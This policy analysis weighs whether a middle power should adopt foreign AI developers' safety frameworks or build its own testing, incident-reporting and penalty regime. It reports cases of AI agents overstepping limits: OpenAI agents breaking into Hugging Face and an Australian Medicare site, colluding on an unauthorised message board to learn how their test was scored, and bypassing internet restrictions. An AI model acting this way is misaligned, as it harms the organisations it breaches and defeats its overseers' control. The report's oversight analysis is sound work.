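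A government may do better if it can offer developers something in return. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the policy analyst Anton Leicht said developers might want deals with middle powers to reduce their political exposure in the United States and avoid local opposition to data centres there, but not if building abroad takes four years. He considers 18 to 24 months realistic for a large data centre. Estmark could therefore offer fast planning permission in exchange for test access.

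Finally, a government can rely on the safety framework that a company publishes, but this gives it no power to demand anything from anyone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the EU have drawn on these frameworks in writing their own rules. California's officials can now demand incident reports from large developers under state law, but Estmark's officials cannot, even though its citizens use the same models.

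### Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore have both written light national rules that a foreign company can follow alongside its own framework. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, when the group launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme for developers of the most advanced systems. Japan's domestic rules have stayed similarly light. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law.

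Japan's main instrument is a 2026 guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI. Ministries use check sheets to require testing and evidence of conformity from suppliers. They must verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model. Both the public body and its contractor must report serious incidents. The guideline specifies the evidence a supplier must produce, wherever it built the model, so an American company can often reuse tests it has already run.

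The Japanese guideline creates no enforceable duty, and no company has to sell to the government. But a Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients of ministry guidance read it as "obey". The expert cited the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, which the government presented as guidance without naming its target, though everyone understood who it was. A country that copied the Japanese text without this habit of compliance would get a weaker rule. Even in Japan, a foreign developer faces this pressure only while it wants public contracts.

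Singapore publishes testing methods and leaves companies to decide whether to use them. Its AI Verify framework names specific technical attacks, which few other governments' toolkits do, and a 2026 starter kit explains how to test applications built on language models. Other guidelines cover safety testing, malicious prompts and data integrity. Singapore's firmest commitment, made in its 2023 national strategy, is that the government itself will test frontier models. It also recommends that companies report incidents above a severity threshold, which it has not yet set.

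Singapore's tests are voluntary, so American and Chinese companies can both use them without breaking a rule at home. This suits Singapore's position between the two powers, but it has no grounds for complaint if a company skips the tests. Japan has more leverage with roughly the same amount of legislation because it can exclude a supplier from government contracts.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

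Schwab and colleagues record which rules on general-purpose AI middle powers have adopted. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but matters as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international talks. They count a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. France and Canada count as middle powers because outside estimates put the models of Mistral AI and Cohere below that threshold.

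The study covers 19 countries and territories from nine regions, plus the EU. The research team made sure it could cover most of the languages, and scored each jurisdiction on six equally weighted groups of indicators, including economic weight, defence and participation in international AI governance. The scores range widely, from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, but this does not make the sample representative.

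Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained rules aimed at the particular dangers of such models. Within each document they looked for four kinds of provision:

- duties to assess risks to a whole sector or society;
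- arrangements for testing models or checking claims about them;
- bans on uses, capabilities or outcomes, and monitoring for breaches;
- duties to report serious incidents.

For each provision, they recorded who had to act, whether the document was binding law, and how firm the wording was. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing. The AI model Claude Opus proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher checked every one against the original text.

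The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents and 205 confirmed absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision in force. For example, 136 provisions concern testing, but only six are binding. Just two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Framework Act. The paper's abstract omits the Korean duty and incorrectly states that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds a developer to evaluate its model.

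They found the same weakness in what happens after a test or an accident. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results. Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 attach no consequence to failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Among the jurisdictions studied, only the EU has a binding law in force that requires developers to report serious incidents.

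The study covers only texts, not practice, and the Japanese and Emirati cases show how much the two can differ. The researchers count each section of a document as one provision, so a long advisory document can have more provisions than a short, strict law. They based their categories partly on EU, OECD and G7 documents, which favours the EU in any comparison. They also left out duties to report near misses.

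For a government considering adoption, the main limitation is that the researchers deliberately excluded voluntary industry commitments and rules on defence and national security, many of which are secret. These are the two kinds of instrument a middle power is choosing between. The results do show how little binding law applies to the developers themselves. In most of these countries, no national rule covers how companies test a model before release, so developers follow their own frameworks. Most of these governments have therefore in effect accepted foreign self-regulation, whether or not they decided to.

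### Why a government might choose adoption

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urges AI safety campaigners to stop using middle powers to put pressure on American and Chinese companies. According to Schwab and colleagues, he considers binding regulation of frontier developers from abroad counterproductive.

Leicht first argues that regulating foreign AI developers doesn't work. The EU's AI Act is the leading attempt, and the EU has delayed its enforcement several times. Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models is well drafted. But he expects that if a requirement became a real burden, a developer would enlist the US administration to get around it. In his view, Europe's earlier success with data protection law depended on officials working out technical rules before politicians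 took much notice, and AI now gets too much political attention for that. He thinks that even a Democratic administration in Washington would not welcome renewed European regulation of American AI companies.

Leicht then argues that it does harm. American opponents can dismiss any safety measure as European, and campaigners who openly try to constrain the United States from outside make treaties harder to reach. Governments also use up bargaining power on a global cause when they could use it to get something their own citizens need. He would rather see middle powers defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, and prepare for AI to eliminate jobs while the profits go to American companies. Their governments have much more control over these matters than over how a company in San Francisco trains a model.

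Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph (2026), who argues that a developer can usually sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. A strict rule in Estmark would then add documentation without changing the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose AI, where rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025), whom they also cite, argues that the EU code's safety measures already apply to the model itself, and that because changing a model for each market is expensive, the code becomes a worldwide baseline for companies that sign it. Estmark could not count on the same effect, because a company that faced an expensive demand there could leave.

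Duplicate rules also impose costs. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk but below South Korea's threshold for its own class of powerful models. Most other countries describe the models they cover in words, so a company has to read each definition and guess whether its model is included. If official guidance is vague, companies build a separate compliance system for each country, and these are expensive to merge later. OpenAI can absorb that expense far more easily than a start-up in Estmark, so cost is a better argument for protecting small domestic firms than for sparing frontier developers.

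Another argument for adopting a foreign standard is that access to frontier models matters more than rules. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) says that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They need the models for that. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (Leicht, 2025) notes that middle powers' access to chips, models and paid services depends on the foreign and trade policies of the great powers. A local testing law could restrict access further. If it delayed a good model by six months, a tax office, for example, would have to work without the model for that time.

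The argument shows that access is valuable, but not that adopting foreign standards secures it. In June the Commerce Department cut off users both in the EU and in countries with no rules on frontier developers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns of the risks of depending on American or Chinese AI and recommends that middle powers build enough domestic capacity to preserve a choice, rather than aim for self-sufficiency.

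Leicht does not recommend accepting that dependence either. In an interview with Reed, he proposed that allied democracies build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years. He objects to using scarce influence to regulate other countries' developers. A government can agree with him and still write strict rules for how its own hospitals and ministries use AI.

Leicht is less convincing when he doubts that the EU's disclosure rules add much to what developers already have to publish under California's law. His doubt is fair for published documents, which anyone can read. But developers report critical safety incidents to Californian officials, and neither Estmark nor Canada has any right to see those reports.

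### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

A government that adopts a company's standard also has to accept the company's revisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each required. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it reached a level without the safeguards in place. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

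Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model's parameters from the most capable state hackers, were beyond any single company. Anthropic said the underlying problem was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

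Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. But it moved stronger protection against theft by states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It also introduced a roadmap of public goals that it calls non-binding, and promised risk reports every three to six months. External review of those reports is required only in some circumstances.

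The old pledge had been weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor approached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate, but the pledge gave no other government a role. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, concedes that it had been easy to mistake the policy for a binding promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that the company was replacing hard commitments with its own judgement, but he gave it credit for admitting this. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

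Suppose Estmark had told its hospitals in 2025 to use only developers that followed this policy. Estmark would have been well informed, because Anthropic lists successive versions on its website and published its reasons for this change the same day. The safeguards would have been the same the day after the change as the day before, but Estmark would have lost the promise about more dangerous future models, which was probably its main reason for citing the policy. It would not have been consulted, because the approvals that Williams and Freund describe belong to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

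Estmark's officials would also have had a drafting problem. If their guidance cited a particular version of the policy, it would now refer to one that Anthropic no longer follows. If it cited the policy as amended, Anthropic could change Estmark's guidance by changing its own document, and it published four more versions between April and July. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that outside bodies overseeing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice, and that countries which regulate should harmonise their rules.

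### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers around the world. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

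METR published its own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test scored them.

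OpenAI responded with restraint. On 18 August it announced that it had paused training to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A month later an agent in another training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI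 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is the best evidence for self-regulation so far. OpenAI stopped valuable work and withheld a product despite heavy commercial pressure, which made users in Estmark safer without any action by their government. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again, and Estmark had no way to object if it thought a two-week pause was too short.

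Estmark would also have learned of the breach late. On 16 July it could have read about an attack on Hugging Face, but if it relied on OpenAI's own reports, it could not have known who was responsible until at least four days later, and it would have waited until late August for a full account. Anthropic's breaches also came to light late. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

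The UK was better placed because it ran its own tests. Its AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs, as Schwab and colleagues note, so British officials knew of the behaviour first-hand. A government therefore learns much more from an agreement that gives its own testers access to a model than from a reference to the developer's framework, though such an agreement gives it no power to intervene.

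None of these imported standards would have protected Estmark from the attack itself. Guidance and purchasing conditions apply to products bought or used in the country, and the agents broke out of a test before any sale. A contractor's duty to report incidents, like the one in Japan's guideline, would probably not have covered the breach either, because such duties apply to the service the government buys, and the breach came from an experiment inside the developer.

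## Building a national regime tied to security

Only law can impose duties on developers for their own experiments. A government writing such a law needs six things: authority over foreign developers, a definition of the models it covers, a body that can test them, a duty to report incidents, a secure way to handle the findings, and penalties it can enforce. It has to build them in roughly that order, because testers cannot demand a model from a company outside the law's reach, and officials cannot punish a company for hiding an incident it had no duty to report. The UK began with the testing body and still lacks most of the rest. Australia's testing body was a few months old when an American AI agent broke into an Australian government website.

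### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then turned to a website where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public query page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and the government rated the impact low.

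This happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The account draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of old training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the following afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence agency, and took the site offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's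 AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, the day a minister's aide texted Services Australia to ask whether anyone had involved the institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. The government has set up a taskforce, is considering whether the breach broke Australian law, and plans AI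 safety legislation for 2027.

### Authority over foreign developers

Most developers of the strongest models are outside British jurisdiction, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs. A state can still regulate a foreign firm that sells something in the country.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these companies since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

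The staffing cost of this approach is modest at first, but the approach may draw considerable political pressure. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, cites a count of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. The EU, Canada and Brazil were among the main targets. A market as large as the EU's can withstand some of this pressure, but a company might leave Estmark rather than appoint a representative there.

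A law based on sales can also miss harm that happens before a model is sold. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that an experiment with an unreleased model, like the one in June, falls outside it. Estmark could cover such cases by making a company responsible whenever its AI enters a computer in Estmark without permission, whether or not the company sells anything there. Ordinary hacking laws may not be enough, because they usually require that a person meant to break in, and Kwon called the Australian breaches accidental. Drafting such a rule would take a few lawyers and some parliamentary time, but enforcing it would be harder, since most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers in another country.

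A government has the strongest authority over organisations within its borders, such as hospitals, banks and cloud companies. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that consumer, competition and procurement law can already do much of the regulating. Relying on these laws is the cheapest option and carries little risk of losing access to foreign models, but the duties fall on people who use a model or are harmed by it, and they may know very little about what happened inside it.

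### Which models the law covers

A compute threshold sets the boundary by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

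A handful of officials can run a compute threshold, because developers count the computation themselves and know in advance whether a planned model will qualify. But computation doesn't directly measure danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same hacking ability from less computation, so a threshold that once caught only the most dangerous models will miss some of them and catch many harmless models.

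A definition can also start from what a model can do. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as an AI system that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by getting round or overriding the authorities. This wording targets the danger directly, but a regulator could apply it only after tests or after the damage, and a company starting a training run could not tell whether the law covered it. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring the inputs that could be used to build such a system. As a private member's bill without government backing, it has little chance of becoming law.

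The House of Commons business committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. Definitions are missing in other countries too. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.

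Estmark could combine the two approaches by using a compute threshold to decide who must register and test results to decide who has further duties. Registration would need two or three officials. The definition would have to include models that a company uses only internally, because the agent that entered the Medicare site was one of them. A low threshold would also cover Estmark's own small developer, which has the fewest resources for the paperwork.

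### Testers and their access to models

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said its remit was the most serious risks, including AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons or cyber-attacks and AI that undermines human control. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its scientists do not decide what counts as bias or look into freedom of speech.

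Britain's AI Security Institute gathers evidence and advises ministers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written answer). The institute therefore still relied on companies to give it access to models voluntarily, which worked well for a while. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

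Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute access to test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

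On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

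British access therefore depends on the consent of both the developer and the US government. A law could require developers to give access as a condition of sale, as the EU has done. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model through its public interface or by other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it. But if Washington told a company not to hand over a model, the company could not sell it in Britain without breaking either American instructions or British law, so it would probably not sell it there. Only an agreement between the two governments would help in that case.

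Testing is also the most expensive part of the regime. On 24 October the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

Most countries cannot spend this much, and critics of national regimes doubt that governments can hire enough testers. Even in Britain, the chair of the Commons science committee warned in 2024 that regulators had too few resources compared with the large developers, according to Computer Weekly. If Estmark employed 24 testers and a full evaluation took eight of them six weeks, they could finish about 26 evaluations a year, assuming they took no leave and built no new tests. This might be enough for the main releases of a few companies, but not for every update.

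But a state can leave some of the testing to others. The committee recommends that Britain give a regulator the power to require independent verification of a developer's safety claims. Estmark could make developers pay for outside tests and have its own staff repeat a sample of them. It would then need fewer testers, but they would have to be skilled enough to notice a weak audit.

The MPs want this regulator to be separate from the AI Security Institute. One reason to separate them is that a company may share less with scientists who can punish it. Another is that research tests change constantly, while a company facing a penalty for failing a test needs to know the method beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the British and American institutes test in different ways, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Two bodies cost more than one, and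 a small state may have to settle for two teams in one building with separate managers.

### Reporting incidents

In the same October speech, Narayan said that the government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. This commitment was looser than the amendments to the bill described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that reporting was only under consideration, with no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

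Her warning follows from the design of the bill. Minister Lloyd explained in *Minister Lloyd cyber security speech at the New Statesman* that it already requires organisations running services such as energy, water and health to report serious incidents. Extending that requirement to AI incidents would be quick, since the regulators and forms exist. But it would not have helped in Australia, where Services Australia had nothing to report until OpenAI wrote to it.

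The delays in the Medicare case had different causes, so a single rule would not have removed them all.

| What happened | Australian dates | Days | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | A duty to monitor agents during training and tests |
| OpenAI knew and Australia did not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A duty on developers to report within a fixed time |
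| Services Australia had the email and the site stayed online | 10 to 15 September | 5 | A contact point with staff day and night |

A duty to report within 72 hours would have brought notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it came. OpenAI may have found the breach before recording it, in which case the gain would have been larger. Earlier notice would not have stopped the agent, which had finished in June and which only monitoring could have caught. But it would have led to an earlier fix for a hole that other attackers could have used for 88 days.

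Both changes are feasible. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training, with an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it should not. This had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. OpenAI did this voluntarily during a public scandal, but a legal deadline would still apply after press attention faded. Kwon said the company would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

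The hard part of drafting is deciding what a company must report. Services Australia marked the Medicare breach as low impact, and the briefing for its minister stated that it had no regulatory implications, so a duty to report only serious incidents might not have covered it. The EU's AI Act has this problem. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but defines these by results such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. An agent that copies file names from a statistics server probably does not qualify. Because the Act sets no fixed deadline, OpenAI could also have said that it was still establishing the facts. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it.

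The law should cover near misses and small incidents because they can add up. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026), who found that neither California's frontier AI law nor the AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. Neither requires reports of near misses. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations are an example of what a rule on combining incidents would bring together. Each recipient saw one odd intrusion, and only OpenAI could see all of them.

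Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that Britain's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from more attacks and how much from more reporting. A fixed definition and a legal duty to report incidents would make such figures easier to interpret. Incident reporting by developers is one of four safeguards Burnham wants other countries to agree to in 2027, but in Britain the duty is still a proposal.

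Reporting costs the state little. A reporting desk needs about five full-time staff to cover all 168 hours of the week, plus a few technicians who can check reports. The developer pays much more if it has to search its records for incidents it missed. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day on its review, using about 7,000 graphics processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. Estmark's own developer could not afford anything like that, so the monitoring duty should grow with the number and power of the agents a company runs.

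A company could also hide an incident, and the victim might never know. The committee recommends better protection for whistleblowers, after former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. This protection is good value for a regulator with a small budget, because engineers inside a company can see problems that inspectors would miss.

### Handling the results

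Test results and incident reports can be dangerous. A full account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would help others do the same, and a report of an unfixed security hole would attract attackers. A state therefore needs staff with security clearance, separate computers, and rules on who may see what. It needs these in place before it receives its first confidential model, because a leak could end the developers' cooperation.

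Britain's solution has been to publish findings with little detail about particular models. By January 2026 the AI Security Institute had published detailed evaluations of two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had also tested 22 unnamed models, making 1.8 million attempts to get past their safeguards and recording more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur. It got past the safeguards of every model it tested. A hospital choosing between two products can learn from these results that neither is safe against a determined attacker, but not which is less safe.

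The institute also reports publicly on the trend across models, and the government says these reports will appear regularly. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the first report showed that testers needed several hours to find a general way around the safeguards, up from minutes for the previous generation of models. This helps in judging the industry as a whole, but it gives Parliament no way to check whether officials acted on a bad result for a particular model.

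The Australian emails show that secrecy can go further than security requires. On 18 September the information security chief of Services Australia texted that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. His agency had taken the vulnerable site offline three days earlier, so publication could no longer help an attacker exploit it. Australians heard about the breach on 24 September. They got the detailed timeline two months later, and only because a senator had asked for the documents.

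The best reply to the objection about secrecy is that a government can disclose an attack without revealing its method. A law could require officials to publish the developer's name, the date, the system and the type of harm within, say, ten days of the flaw being fixed, while keeping the technical method confidential for as long as it remains useful to attackers. A small parliamentary committee with security clearance could see everything. Publishing these notices would take some staff time and lose the government some goodwill among developers, who dislike being named in them. If officials also withheld the names, buyers and voters would have to trust the government's judgement with no way to check it.

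### Penalties and the risk of losing models

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the duties, withholding information, or refusing access for an evaluation. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but the power to fine these developers began on schedule in August 2026.

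A fine of this size matters to the companies because they earn a great deal in Europe and have offices and bank accounts there. Estmark could write the same percentage into its law but might never collect the fine from a company with no assets in the country. Its realistic penalties would be excluding a developer from public contracts or ordering cloud companies in Estmark to stop offering a model. Both would take effect quickly but would also hurt Estmark's own users.

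British MPs want their proposed regulator to be able to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit releases, and suspend services. The regulator could enforce a suspension in Britain, but it could stop a training run in San Francisco only if American authorities or the company cooperated. The government has rejected a legal "kill switch" for AI, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that one could work only with international agreement.

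Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. A Chinese developer with no office in Britain has little reason to pay a British fine, and nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. The committee lists weak safeguards for these irreversible releases among its ten gaps. A state can regulate companies that host or sell the model within its borders, but those rules don't reach anyone who runs a private copy.

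The main argument against all these regulatory powers is that developers will respond by withholding models. It has some force, particularly for small markets, where the lost sales would cost a developer almost nothing. But Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers when no British law compelled it to do anything, so a country cannot count on keeping access by declining to regulate.

The risk also depends on the duty. A rule that forbids a release until officials have finished testing can delay a model directly. Estmark could reduce the delay by letting the release go ahead if testing takes more than 30 days, but a slow or understaffed team would then let models through unexamined. A duty to report incidents does not delay releases, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one.

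Estmark's tax office would make 70,000 more errors a year with its fallback than with its current model. If the next model brings an equal improvement, a testing rule that delayed it by six months would lead to about 35,000 avoidable errors, while a reporting rule would lead to none. Estmark therefore has good reason to make reporting compulsory from the start and to require testing before release only where a failure would do more harm than the delay.

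## Separating security-sensitive uses from commercial ones

To apply that rule, Estmark's officials have to decide where a failure would do so much harm. If they draw the line too widely, shops wait months for a better chatbot, but if it is too narrow, a power company may connect an untested model to the grid. The line also affects which suppliers a public office can buy from and which foreign customers a data centre can serve. Officials can base it on who uses a system, what they use it for, what the model can do, or who supplies and controls it.

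### Who uses it

A government can treat a system as sensitive whenever its armed forces or intelligence services use it. The American memorandum NSPM-11, for instance, applies to those agencies and not to hospitals or banks. This is the easiest line to apply because the contract names the buyer. It covers even routine software, such as a program for scheduling army lorry repairs with records that could show an enemy where the units are.

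It misses everything run by civilians rather than security agencies, including power companies' systems and the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare site. It also misses military users who are not named in the contract, such as an army that works through a contractor or downloads an open-weight model without telling anyone. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argued that controls meant to stop military AI from spreading cannot work while armed forces can adapt commercial models and developers train those models on personal data. The paper suggested that governments might have to keep military systems separate from commercial models. The Pentagon has instead bought models from commercial developers, including Anthropic.

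Even a careful seller can be wrong about the customer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* describes an investigation by CBS News and a non-profit research group into RiCloud AI, an American company with priority access to Nvidia's chips and a parent company in Shenzhen. RiCloud had agreed to lease 300 servers containing Nvidia's latest chips to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan. A regulator who checked only the customer's name would have had no sign that the lease involved advanced chips.

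### What they use it for

Officials can list sensitive uses of AI, such as running a power grid or guiding a weapon, and apply the rules to anyone who uses AI for them. South Korea's AI Framework Act, also known as the AI Basic Act, does something similar with its "high-impact" categories. A list of uses covers private operators and weak models, which makes sense because even a weak model can cause a blackout if engineers let it operate switches.

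But harm can occur outside any listed use, as it did in OpenAI's experiments. The risks of small uses can also add up. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* points out that the Korean framework leaves most low-risk systems with little or no regulation, although systematic misuse of them could create a serious security threat. If a thousand shops run the same chatbot, one flaw could expose all their customers.

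Firms can avoid a list of security-sensitive uses by describing a product in different terms. A supplier can sell a grid tool as an assistant for maintenance staff and insist that engineers make the decisions. A power company can also buy an ordinary office assistant and connect it to the network diagrams a year later.

Exemptions for harmless uses have the same weakness. The American rule of November 2026 on renting out advanced chips exempts commercial recommender systems. The rule, as quoted by WilmerHale, defines these as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products or content. A customer could run recommendations by day and train a language model on the same chips at night. The exporter has to report the rental arrangement to BIS, but only the data centre's usage records would reveal the training.

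### What the model can do

Under a capability test, officials classify a model by measuring whether it can do things such as break into computers or help someone make a pathogen. They can run the test before anyone has chosen a use for the model, and apply it equally to foreign and domestic models. The test can also cover a developer's internal experiments if the law includes unreleased models.

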